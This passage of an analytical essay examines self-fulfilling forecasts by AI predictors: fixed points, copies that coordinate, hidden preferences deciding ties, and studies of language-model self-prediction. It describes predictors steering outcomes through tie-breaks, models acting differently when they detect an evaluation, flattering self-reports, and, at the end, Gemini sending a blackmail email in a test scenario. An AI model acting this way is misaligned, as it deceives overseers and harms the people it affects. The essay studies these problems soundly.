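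Developers can run many copies of a model, train a successor from it, or train several models on nearly the same data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that systems with separate origins may arrive at similar solutions because they face similar tasks. In each case, a predictor's answer may be evidence of what another system will answer.

One proposed safeguard is to ask the predictor only about times or imagined worlds in which it doesn't exist, so that its answer can't affect the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues object that if similarly trained models exist there, the predictor may reason that their outputs will match its own, and choose a forecast that would be self-fulfilling for all of them. The researchers call this "essentially isomorphic" to the original problem, meaning that it has the same structure, and therefore prefer forecasts of worlds without any powerful AI.

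We can test how close the two problems are with a simple formula. Suppose the other system's answer matches the predictor's with probability c, and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution q that has nothing to do with the predictor. If the predictor answers x, its chance of being right is

c + (1 − c)q(x).

If three possible answers have q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and c = 0.6, their chances of being right are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.68. The outside evidence still ranks the answers in the same order, but the best one leads the next by only 0.08, compared with 0.20 if the systems were unrelated.

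| Similarity c | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Lead of first over second | Trials of each answer needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.08 | about 230 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.02 | about 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.002 | about 12,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no lead to detect |

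The last column uses two standard errors as the test. At c = 0.99, one answer is still best, but a built-in bias worth 0.003 of accuracy would override it. The two problems are therefore equivalent only when c = 1, although they become hard to tell apart well before that.

If the predictor draws its answer at random from a forecast p, the other system's answer has the distribution cp + (1 − c)q. This is the share-price formula, except that c now measures similarity instead of influence, so the predictor can face the same problem without influencing anyone. When c is less than 1, the only honest forecast is again q.

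An operator can't read c directly from how often two models agree, because some of that agreement is chance. Two unrelated models that both draw answers from q agree 38% of the time, while two models with c = 0.6 agree about 75% of the time.

The other system must also be answering the same question. A forecast of which French city an exact copy will name is still grounded.

### Causal and evidential reasoning about a similar system

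The formula is based on *evidential* reasoning, in which a choice counts as evidence about anything correlated with it. A score-maximiser also reasons this way. An evidential predictor that optimises for accuracy gives the first answer whenever c is below 1.

*Causal* reasoning counts only what a choice brings about. If the other system runs on a separate computer and never sees the forecast, the forecast can't change that system's answer. A causal predictor therefore rejects the comparison between 0.80 and 0.68, because the two figures are based on different assumptions about what the other system does. It forms a single belief about the other system's answer and then picks the most likely option.

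That belief, however, depends on which answer the predictor expects to give. Suppose c = 0.6 and the predictor is sure that it will give the third answer. It then assigns chances of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.68 to the other system giving the first, second and third answers. The third looks best, so the predictor gives it, as it expected to. If it had expected to give the first answer, the chances would have been 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, and it would have given the first.

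With these numbers, all three answers are self-confirming when c is above about 0.23. A causal predictor can therefore have several stable answers even when the evidential ranking is still clear, and its starting expectation determines which answer it reaches.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor that followed causal decision theory would ignore effects that arise only from its similarity to another system. A predictor that followed a stricter "lonely" version would also ignore its direct influence on other agents. They doubt that developers could control which decision theory a model learns, or that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor. In the example above, causal reasoning stops the predictor from choosing an answer because of what that answer implies about the other system, but it doesn't make the answer unique.

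A predictor can't change an earlier model's saved answers, so its own inclination can only be evidence about them. But if developers train a successor on the predictor's forecasts, those forecasts help cause the successor's answers, and even a causal predictor has to account for that.

### Two copies that forecast each other

Suppose two copies of a predictor each have to forecast whether the other will answer A or B. Both are right if their answers match and wrong otherwise. This is a *coordination game*, like two friends trying to choose the same meeting place. It has three equilibria, in which both copies answer A, both answer B, or each chooses between A and B with equal odds. With k possible answers there are 2^k − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty group of answers the copies could choose among with equal odds, so three answers give 7 and ten give 1,023.

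Copies that use no randomness and receive the same input always agree, so they score perfectly even if they know nothing about each other. A small difference in the input can make them disagree. If both name the first option listed, but one reads "A or B" and the other reads "B or A", they will be wrong every time.

Maxwell noted that two predictors with no self-knowledge could also move towards a fixed point by learning each other's forecasts. Whether they reach one can depend on the order in which they update. If one starts with A and the other with B, and each switches to the other's last answer at the same time, they swap answers forever, but if they take turns, they agree after one step.

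*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the example of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent and an exact copy of it each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal reasoning favours defecting, because it earns the agent one more point whatever the copy does. But evidential reasoning favours cooperating, because the copy will make the same choice, and the agent gets more if both cooperate than if both defect.

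The evidential reasoner can choose here because the two matching outcomes have different values. In the forecasting game, two A answers are exactly as accurate as two B answers, so a reasoner who is certain that its copy will match still has no reason to choose either answer.

### When a model's own output is not evidence

A predictor may be right to treat its answer as evidence about a copy, but it can go badly wrong if it treats the answer as evidence about everything else. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion*. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the record of an expert who always knew which box held the prize and opened it. When the expert opens a box, the model correctly predicts a prize.

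The model then has to choose a box itself. It lacks the expert's information, so it picks at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the true probability is one half. The correct method is to treat the choice as an *intervention*, which means the model learns only from what it finds in the box, not from having made the choice.

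The model's mistake is in how well informed it assumes it is. Suppose it assigns probability k to being as well informed as the expert and 1 − k to guessing. After it picks a box, it should expect the prize with probability k + (1 − k)/2, which has the same form as the formula for similar systems, with k in place of c. The deluded model behaves as if k were 1, because every choice in its training data came from someone who knew where the prize was. A model that correctly classed itself as guessing would set k to 0 and reach the correct answer of one half, even if it treated its choice as evidence.

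Ortega and colleagues also tested a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert the model imitated chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of twenty rounds, the model treated its own choices as evidence, and in two of them it settled mainly on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm paid out only five times. In another three runs of twenty rounds, the model treated its choices as interventions and moved towards the best arm each time.

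A model can persist with a losing arm if it mistakes its own choices for the expert's. Choosing an arm multiplies by 6 the model's odds that the arm is better than any given rival. A failed pull divides those odds by 3, so choosing an arm and losing still doubles them.

Language models can make this mistake in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence of what the menu contains. The problem is negligible when the model's observations make the hidden facts clear, for example when the assistant can read the menu.

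Their remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model predicts what the expert would do and then makes its own choice. The expert then reveals the ideal choice, and the training program scores the model on the probability it gave that choice. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, because recordings no longer apply once the model departs from them. Doing without such an expert was an open problem when they wrote. The method can't teach a model to answer a self-predicting question, because no expert could reveal the right answer in advance.

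### Agents that forecast themselves along with the world

The idealised agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own actions as evidence by design. Their hypotheses describe whole *universes*, including the agent itself, whereas an ordinary learning agent's hypotheses cover only its surroundings. Every action the agent takes therefore changes its beliefs about the world as well as about itself. One reason for this design is that current large models estimate probabilities in much the same way, and make it hard to mark an action as an intervention.

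The framework measures how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two universes, one where it and its twin both answer A and one where they both answer B. When it learns its own answer, it can infer the twin's, which gives it one bit of information about the twin. If it thought the two answers were independent, it would learn nothing about the twin's answer from its own.

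The paper proves that an idealised agent that favours simple universes will always expect some similarity of this kind, because a universe that reuses one program for several agents has a shorter description. This resembles Hubinger's argument that a network saves space by using its own machinery to represent itself. But the proof concerns an ideal measure of simplicity and doesn't show that ordinary training has the same bias.

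These agents eventually forecast themselves and one another correctly if their hypotheses include the universe they inhabit. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet. Adding one agent's behaviour to a second agent's hypotheses may make the second agent act in a way that the first agent's hypotheses don't include, and correcting those hypotheses may change the first agent's behaviour in turn. The paper solves this with reflective oracles and a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, a prediction method that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same method. It also cites Wyeth and Hutter (2025) on a similar agent whose own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses and which fails to learn from certain sequences.

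More than one self-prediction can turn out to be correct. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.7 that it always answers A and with probability 0.3 that it always answers B. Once it answers, it rules out the other hypothesis and becomes certain of its future answers. The paper's agents choose actions for reward, so if B brings more reward, the agent will answer B and then correctly conclude that it lives in a universe where it always answers B. The paper describes such agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in. If the only reward is accuracy, the two universes are equally good. A predictor that draws its answer from its beliefs would say A with probability 0.7, and that draw would fix every later answer.

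In ordinary learning, enough data can correct a poor starting belief because the facts don't depend on that belief. The paper notes that this no longer holds when the true universe includes the agent, since changing the agent's initial beliefs or planning method can change its behavior and therefore which universe is the true one. Of two agents with different starting beliefs, one could always answer A and the other always B, and each would be forecasting itself correctly.

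## Whether hidden preferences decide when accuracy does not

When two predictors give opposite answers and both turn out to be right, the difference may come from an accident of training or from a preference about what the answer leads to. Checking whether their forecasts come true can't show which.

### Why a preference would cost nothing

The worry rests on a short argument:

1. On a self-predicting question, A and B are equally accurate.
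2. The predictor gives one of them, so something determines which.
3. Suppose two predictors agree on every other question, but one answers A here and the other answers B. They do equally well on every test of accuracy, so no such test can tell their tie-breaks apart.
4. A preference about outcomes could therefore determine the answer without making the predictor any less accurate.

On an ordinary question, letting a preference shift the forecast makes it less accurate. For example, a predictor that prefers people to carry umbrellas might announce a 0.5 chance of rain when the true chance is 0.3. This adds 0.04 to its expected Brier loss, so training pushes the forecast back towards 0.3. On the A-or-B question, training doesn't push the forecast towards either answer.

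Heitzig has the same worry about oracles with several self-consistent answers. He writes that a capable system could favor the answers that lead to outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict.

The tie in accuracy need not be exact. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all come true, and by his formula a forecast of 0.795 produces a chance of about 0.794. Detecting that error at two standard errors would take roughly 900,000 comparable startups. But because 0.8 is unstable, repeated corrections would move a forecast of 0.795 down to 0.1 and one of 0.805 up to 0.9. A preference could therefore decide the founder's future with a loss of accuracy too small to measure in practice.

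The argument shows only that a preference could settle the answer. In the comments under Maxwell's post, Abram Demski wrote that a system that deliberately turns its forecasts into fixed points has "handles" for selecting which prophecies come true, and something has to control them, "if only by random selection". A system that doesn't look for fixed points lacks these handles, but it may still drift into a self-fulfilling answer or keep contradicting itself forever.

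### The paperclip box

The example that won Bunthut Maxwell's prize shows how such a tie-break could escape notice. The predictor is a box on the user's desk, but it doesn't know this. It believes that the box always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. Suppose there are two self-fulfilling forecasts for the probability that the user's digital records survive the century, 0.2 and 0.8. The predictor reports 0.2, the user neglects the backups and prints more documents, and 0.2 becomes the correct probability. Both forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0.16, so the predictor would look well calibrated even over thousands of similar questions.

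Bunthut also asked whether the user could avoid the problem with a conditional question, such as "How likely are my records to survive if I buy a second backup drive?" The answer depends on the circumstances in which the user would buy one. If the user would mostly do so because of a forecast from the box, the box's forecasts have shaped those circumstances too, and the drive may not help. The question is safer if the user will act at once, before hearing another forecast. Bunthut doubted that this would work when several people act on the forecasts, unless they coordinate.

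The example leaves out how the predictor came to believe something so odd about the box. If it had a long record of the box making forecasts unrelated to paperclips, it would have good evidence against the belief. The belief can be refuted until the predictor begins to act on it.

### Hypotheses that are agents

Vanessa Kosoy described another way hidden preferences could affect forecasts. A predictor that weighs many hypotheses about the world might include some that are intelligent agents with goals. Such an agent could forecast correctly for a long time to gain weight in the predictor, then make a forecast designed to have irreversible effects. The hypothesis would lose weight if that forecast turned out false, though perhaps too late to prevent those effects, and would gain weight if the forecast was self-fulfilling.

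How much an agent gains from self-fulfilling forecasts depends on how the predictor turns its beliefs into answers. Suppose the predictor initially gives 1% of the weight to a hypothesis that always forecasts A, and 99% to one that gives A and B equal probability. The combined probability of A is then 50.5%.

If the predictor always gives the likelier answer, it predicts A, and A comes true. This outcome had probability 1 under the first hypothesis and one half under the second, so the odds on the first hypothesis double. After seven questions it has 56% of the weight, and after fourteen it has more than 99%.

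If the predictor draws its answer at random from its beliefs, it gives B on the first question almost half the time, which refutes the hypothesis that always forecasts A. The chance that this hypothesis survives and takes over is exactly 1%, the weight it started with. Kosoy assumed random draws because the single most likely version of a long text is often very atypical. With random draws, an agent gains weight whenever the predictor gives that agent's self-fulfilling forecast, but on average it gains nothing from self-predicting questions. To gain weight on average, it would have to forecast grounded questions better than its rivals do.

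Kosoy expected a powerful predictor to come across such hypotheses, because it would consider that another agent might be simulating its universe. She cited an earlier argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that distant agents could use this to influence the predictor's forecasts. This route is speculative and hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that any realistic learning algorithm has to approximate this kind of reasoning in some sense.

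### Why the most even-handed forecast doesn't close the gap

One contributor to an alignment forum, who thought the wider problem was fairly tractable, conceded that it isn't enough to require the *maximum-entropy* answer, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. This rule seems to force a forecast of 0.5 on the A-or-B question, but the contributor noted that the predictor's information includes the fact that its forecast is partly about itself.

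However, the known facts can include facts about the predictor itself. If it knows that it will answer A whenever A sells more paper, the most even forecast consistent with that knowledge is certainty of A. The preference then decides the forecast, even though the predictor has followed the rule.

The startup example shows a different problem with the rule. Of the three fixed points, the rule selects 0.8 because it has the highest entropy, at 0.72 bits against 0.47 for each of the other two. But 0.8 is unstable, so an error too small to measure can lead from it to either of the others.

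As a fix, the contributor suggested that the predictor give the forecast it would give if it knew it had no influence. But many possible predictors might independently settle on the same strategy, and each could then treat its own choice as evidence of what the others would do. The contributor ended up recommending that developers train in an additional bias to gain more control over how the model spreads its probability.

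### Why the gap may stay empty

Training does not create a preference just because it cannot penalize one. Bengio and colleagues rely on this in their case for a predictor without aims. They want training to depend only on a fixed dataset and a starting set of beliefs, so that the effects of the predictor's answers never influence how it learns. Training would then not directly select for predictors that cause harm, and could produce one only by accident. They also argue that such accidents are rare, because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit together.

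A predictor might face twenty A-or-B questions, where one answer to each would help bring about some outcome. If training settled each answer by a separate coin toss, the chance of all twenty helping would be about one in a million. With a single question, it would be one half. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their claim to harms that need many coordinated errors. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare at the start. They support this assumption with plausibility arguments.

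The coin-toss picture may also understate the chance of a consistent preference. A single short rule, such as "pick whichever option uses more paper", would fix all twenty answers, and training tends to favour short rules. "Pick the first option listed" is shorter still, and a network can follow it without working out any consequences. But a good predictor already works out consequences to forecast them, so the rule about paper might add very little complexity. A rule that minimises paper use is just as short, so neither should be more likely unless something in training favours one of them. This makes an accidental preference hard to rule out in any one predictor, but it gives us no reason to expect many predictors to share the same one.

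The number of possible answers also limits what a preference could do. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a choice between A and B carries at most one bit, and a probability given to two decimal places carries at most about 6.7. A predictor would need about twenty A-or-B answers to single out one outcome in a million. The limit is less reassuring for open-ended self-predicting questions, such as "What will your next paragraph be?", because a model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens has up to 16.6 bits to use on each.

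A preference also can't decide between A and B unless someone acts on the answer. If nobody reads the reply, both answers lead to the same future. When people do act on it, one bit can have a large effect. For example, a newspaper's yes-or-no forecast of a bank run could empty the bank.

### A test for bias, chance and preference

A predictor that answers A may have a fixed bias towards the letter, may have picked A at random, or may prefer what answering A causes. We can tell these explanations apart by keeping the question the same and changing the consequences of the answers.

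Suppose researchers ask a predictor, "Will your answer to this question be A or B?" In version 1, they tell it truthfully that the office will order more paper if it answers A and none if it answers B. In version 2, they swap the consequences. They ask each version 200 times, starting afresh each time. The table gives invented results for four predictors.

| Predictor (invented data) | Answers A when A orders paper | Answers A when B orders paper | Lean towards the letter A | Lean towards paper |
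|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | 90% | 92% | +41 points | −1 point |
| Random draw | 52% | 48% | 0 | +2 points |
| Preference | 92% | 10% | +1 point | +41 points |
| Bias and preference | 95% | 55% | +25 points | +20 points |

The lean towards the letter is the average of the two percentages minus 50. The lean towards paper is half the difference between them. With 200 trials of each version, the standard error of either lean is at most 2.5 points, so the random predictor's two-point lean could easily be due to chance. All 1,600 answers are correct, so a test of accuracy would have found no difference among the four predictors.

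In a single model, a bias that arose by chance during training can look like a fixed one. Researchers could distinguish the two by retraining the model several times from different random starts and checking whether the direction of the bias varies.

A predictor that leans towards paper might only be choosing whichever letter appears next to the word "paper", which changes between versions. To check this, researchers could add a version in which answering A *cancels* an order of paper. A predictor that follows the word would still choose A, but one that prefers paper would switch to B.

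The paperclip box would pass these checks and show a strong lean towards paperclips. Its tie-break depends on what the answer brings about, so in practice it works as a hidden preference, although it began as a belief. Convincing evidence that the box breaks ties in some other way should change its answers, but would not change those of a predictor that favoured paperclips for their own sake.

The test can also miss a preference if the predictor doesn't believe the consequences are real, or if it recognises the test and answers differently. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

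### Where a preference could come from

The reply that training doesn't create preferences depends on the training method. Bengio and colleagues themselves argue that the usual methods for language models do create them. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which makes an output more likely if human evaluators prefer it. This rewards outputs for one of their effects, the evaluator's approval.

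Developers could also do something similar without noticing. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, imagined people who had a predictor forecast the future and then trained it on what happened. They might think of this as ordinary training on data, but the predictor could now change the data it had to match. Maxwell replied that his argument was about predictors trained on fixed data.

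A preference that developers instil through training on other questions should show up most clearly where accuracy does little to determine the answer. Suppose reinforcement multiplies the odds of any answer by seven if it leads to an outcome that evaluators like. On a self-predicting question where the model was evenly split, the favoured answer rises from 50% to 87.5%. On a question where the model was 99.9% sure of the correct answer, a favoured wrong answer rises from 0.1% to only 0.7%. A favoured wrong answer that started at 10% rises to about 44%, but an ordinary test would reveal the resulting loss of accuracy.

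*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that comes close to the test with swapped consequences. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message offering it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a probability puzzle about dice, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it tends to avoid. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

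The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, and the model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. They swapped which task went with heads, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result. The version trained only to predict text usually gave each outcome about 50%, so the bias towards the preferred task came from later training.

No coin existed, so no fact could prove the model wrong, but a good predictor of how such messages continue would still give heads and tails roughly equal chances, so this isn't quite a tie-break. If the user had tossed a real coin, the model's forecast in the example would have had an expected log loss of about 2.25, compared with 0.69 for an even forecast. The lean was therefore strong enough to override accuracy, and on a self-predicting question accuracy would not counteract it at all.

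It is less clear that the model was choosing between outcomes. The unwanted task in the example is plainly harmful, and Marks and colleagues also found that models with this later training strongly resist continuing some kinds of harmful text, even when they aren't writing as the assistant. The model may have been avoiding such text, regardless of which task it would have to do. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless tasks, where the model only mildly prefers one to the other, would help separate these explanations.

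Marks and colleagues describe several views of what such a model is. In one view, the model is still purely a predictor, and later training has only changed how it represents the assistant character whose words it predicts. They think the strictest version of this view, in which training examples serve only as evidence about that character, is probably too strong. In another view, later training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character to portray. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might end up with a mechanism that searches for the most engaging character, even if no character has engagement as a goal. Asking the assistant about its preferences wouldn't reveal this preference for engagement, because the assistant wouldn't have it, but varying the consequences and counting the answers still could.

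## What language models do when asked to predict themselves

No published study appears to have asked a language model to predict its own answer while varying the consequences of that answer. The coin experiment at Anthropic varied the consequences, but the model was continuing a message about a user's coin, so it wasn't predicting its own answer. Other experiments have covered parts of the problem, testing how accurate models are about their own behaviour, what they pick when nothing favours any option, and whether copies of a model can settle on the same arbitrary choice.

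### Self-prediction on grounded questions

In a large recent test, models' predictions of their own behaviour reflected little beyond general knowledge about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations of how often a model does things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. They asked each model to predict its own rate in every condition, such as each exam subject, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and measured rates rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that the predictions gave no indication of the measured rates. They tested nine models and ran the three most advanced (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning.

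When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. When they were given the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24. But the same models' answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted each model's behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. Averaging removes noise, so that figure may exaggerate how informative the other models' predictions were. Without averaging, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

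Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On harmful behaviours, models that saw only the description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a grounded question, measurements can reveal this bias. If the options in a self-predicting question were "honest" and "dishonest", the same bias could determine the answer without making the prediction less accurate.

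In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found errors on much simpler questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a short arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a misleading statement to it, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten. In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its answers to the two would differ, and both models answered no. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of common Python functions, but only one of five samples did.

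Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models on questions like these. The models' scores improved, but training didn't consistently make a model the best predictor of itself. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although self-prediction had an advantage on one task when the researchers paired Qwen with a different model.

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it has to predict. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and they call it a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, and training it to report 30% lowers the actual rate to 20%. Its report is now out of date, and training it on the new rate may change the behaviour again. The question still has a right answer, since anyone can measure the current rate, but that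 answer now depends partly on what the developers taught the model to report. How much this matters probably depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the correct answers during training and found no significant difference from using the original ones.

### When a model predicts itself better than others can

The best-known evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is now dated. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) quoted a prompt to a model and asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They didn't ask for the whole response, because a model could get that right by ignoring the question and answering the quoted prompt.

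They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. They tested both on new types of prompt, then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The table shows their results alongside those of Blandfort and Pawar.

| Study | What was to be predicted | The model's own prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of Llama's replies | 48.5% correct | GPT-4o: 31.8% |
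| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% correct | Llama: 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% correct | GPT-4o: 76.5% |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour across many conditions | Correlation 0.24 | Same question about AI agents in general: 0.28 |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's replies stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its weaker results. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. But the models couldn't beat a simple guess when predicting features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character.

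Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that across all their tasks, models without any fine-tuning generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a given position in its reply, from the first to the tenth. In another, it had to predict, without reasoning step by step, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose if it did reason step by step. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found about one time in fifty.

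These results are consistent with the negative ones if models can anticipate a single short reply but not their general tendencies. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate the start of its reply internally and then read off the letter it needs. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a single run of the network can contain such a reply, but not the rate at which the model gives in over hundreds of conversations.

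Researchers also disagree about what the advantage on short replies means. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that models predict one another better the more alike they are, and a model is more like itself than like any other model. They tested this by comparing what 21 models stated about language with the probabilities the models gave to actual text, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

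Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar distinction. They agree that a model that simulated its own reply would gain information that outsiders lack, but it could do this without representing its own internal states as such. Similarly, in Hubinger's dispute with Maxwell, reusing a prediction procedure was easier to defend than identifying with the machine that runs it. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success in those experiments didn't require inside knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls the overall evidence mixed.

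Simulation wouldn't help a model answer a self-predicting question such as "What is the first letter of your answer to this question?", because it would lead to an endless regress and never produce a letter. A high score on Binder's questions is therefore of little use in predicting which letter the model would give.

### Choices with no right answer

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, contains a task much closer to a tie-break. The model reads a scenario in which two decision rules fit equally well and predicts which one it would use. Lindsey reports that every model tested did only marginally better than chance at this prediction. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

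Other tasks in the dataset ask a model to pick words and produce them with stated probabilities, for example one word 70% of the time and another 30%. The model can pick any words, but it has to match the stated percentages. To do so, it would also have to allow for the temperature the operator uses to generate text. If the model gives the first word a probability of 70%, that word appears 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 84% of the time at 0.5.

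Models don't seem to have special access to their own temperature setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to report it. When asked to "generate a crazy sentence", a model often reported a high temperature even when its temperature was low. Models were also no better at judging the temperature of their own text than of other models' text. A model may therefore be unable to tell how random its answer to the A-or-B question will be.

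Models' free choices are often far from random. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) put 28 questions to more than 20 models. Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham the same questions in 2010. Each question offered several options and had no correct answer. The models answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

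Aharon and colleagues measured how concentrated the answers were by taking the chance that two randomly chosen answers match and multiplying it by the number of options. An even spread scores 1. If four options are chosen 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, two answers match 52% of the time, so the score is 2.08. When told simply to pick an answer, the models concentrated their choices more than people did. They relied heavily on cues such as the order of the options. On the Nottingham questions, they tended to choose options that were central in some way.

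The models kept such habits even when they reasoned more. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote longer and more elaborate justifications but still fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. On the A-or-B question, such a model might well answer A because of a built-in bias toward the option that comes first. The experiment couldn't reveal a preference, since the answers had no consequences outside the game.

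### Matching a copy

Aharon and colleagues also asked the models to guess what another participant would choose and, separately, to coordinate with that participant. The models' lead over people narrowed, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched one another more often than mixed groups did, which the researchers attribute to less varied output. Such models can agree because they share tendencies, even if neither has information that the other is similar.

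A habit such as taking the first option doesn't produce agreement when the copies see the options in different orders. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans gave the models a better rule and raised agreement to human levels or above, even between different models. Asking for the option that would stand out most to people had little effect.

A good self-model could help copies of a model coordinate. Suppose two copies independently answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so they match 58% of the time. If each knew that it usually answers A and that the other is a copy, both could answer A every time and always match. Their tendency to answer A is a grounded fact, because anyone could learn it by sampling their usual answers.

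Binder and colleagues tested whether training in self-prediction brought this benefit, using a task in which a model had to coordinate with copies of itself. GPT-4o scored −0.05 before training and 0 afterwards, which they considered low. Neither experiment isolates the effect of telling a model that its partner is a copy. To do that, researchers would have to change only the description of the partner, keeping the options and the goal of matching the same.

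### Continuing examples of bad behaviour

One proposed test for telling a predictor from an agent is to fill a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly and see what it does next. An agent that cares about behaving well has no reason to stop behaving well because of earlier lapses, whereas a predictor should treat the examples as evidence about the character whose words it is continuing.

To take invented numbers, suppose a predictor assigns a 1% probability to continuing the words of an assistant that misbehaves 90% of the time, and a 99% probability to continuing those of one that misbehaves 2% of the time. One example of misbehavior raises the first probability to 31%, and a second raises it to 95%. The predictor now assigns an 86% probability to misbehavior in the next reply, so if it writes what it predicts, it will probably misbehave.

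The test has two weaknesses. An agent might continue the bad behaviour because it takes the examples as a sign of what the user wants. A predictor might not continue it if training had made a bad assistant seem very unlikely. If the predictor above started with a one-in-a-million probability that the assistant was bad, it would need four bad examples before that became the more likely explanation.

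### Gemini in settings it recognises as artificial

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaves badly even when its reasoning shows that it has recognised a scenario as artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in three settings. The first has 40 scenarios in which a task conflicts with ethics, such as a clinic that must pass an audit even though some patient records are incomplete. The second is a number-guessing game in which the model can cheat by opening the file with the answer. In the third, the model plays Alex, an AI at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it, and blackmail is the only way to stop him.

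The researchers used another language model to judge whether Gemini had behaved ethically and whether it had clearly treated the scenario as simulated or fictional in its reasoning. In the runs where it had treated the scenario that way, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it faced a puzzle or a simulation.

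*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that Gemini behaved unethically about 25% of the time even when it suspected a safety test. In one blackmail run, it drafted a threatening email, described the prompt as "a clear AI safety sandbox", judged that the draft "perfectly fits the scenario" and sent it. The essay explains this as forecasting. On this account, Gemini writes whatever continues the story most coherently, and a story with a secret affair, a deadline and no other way out leads naturally to blackmail.

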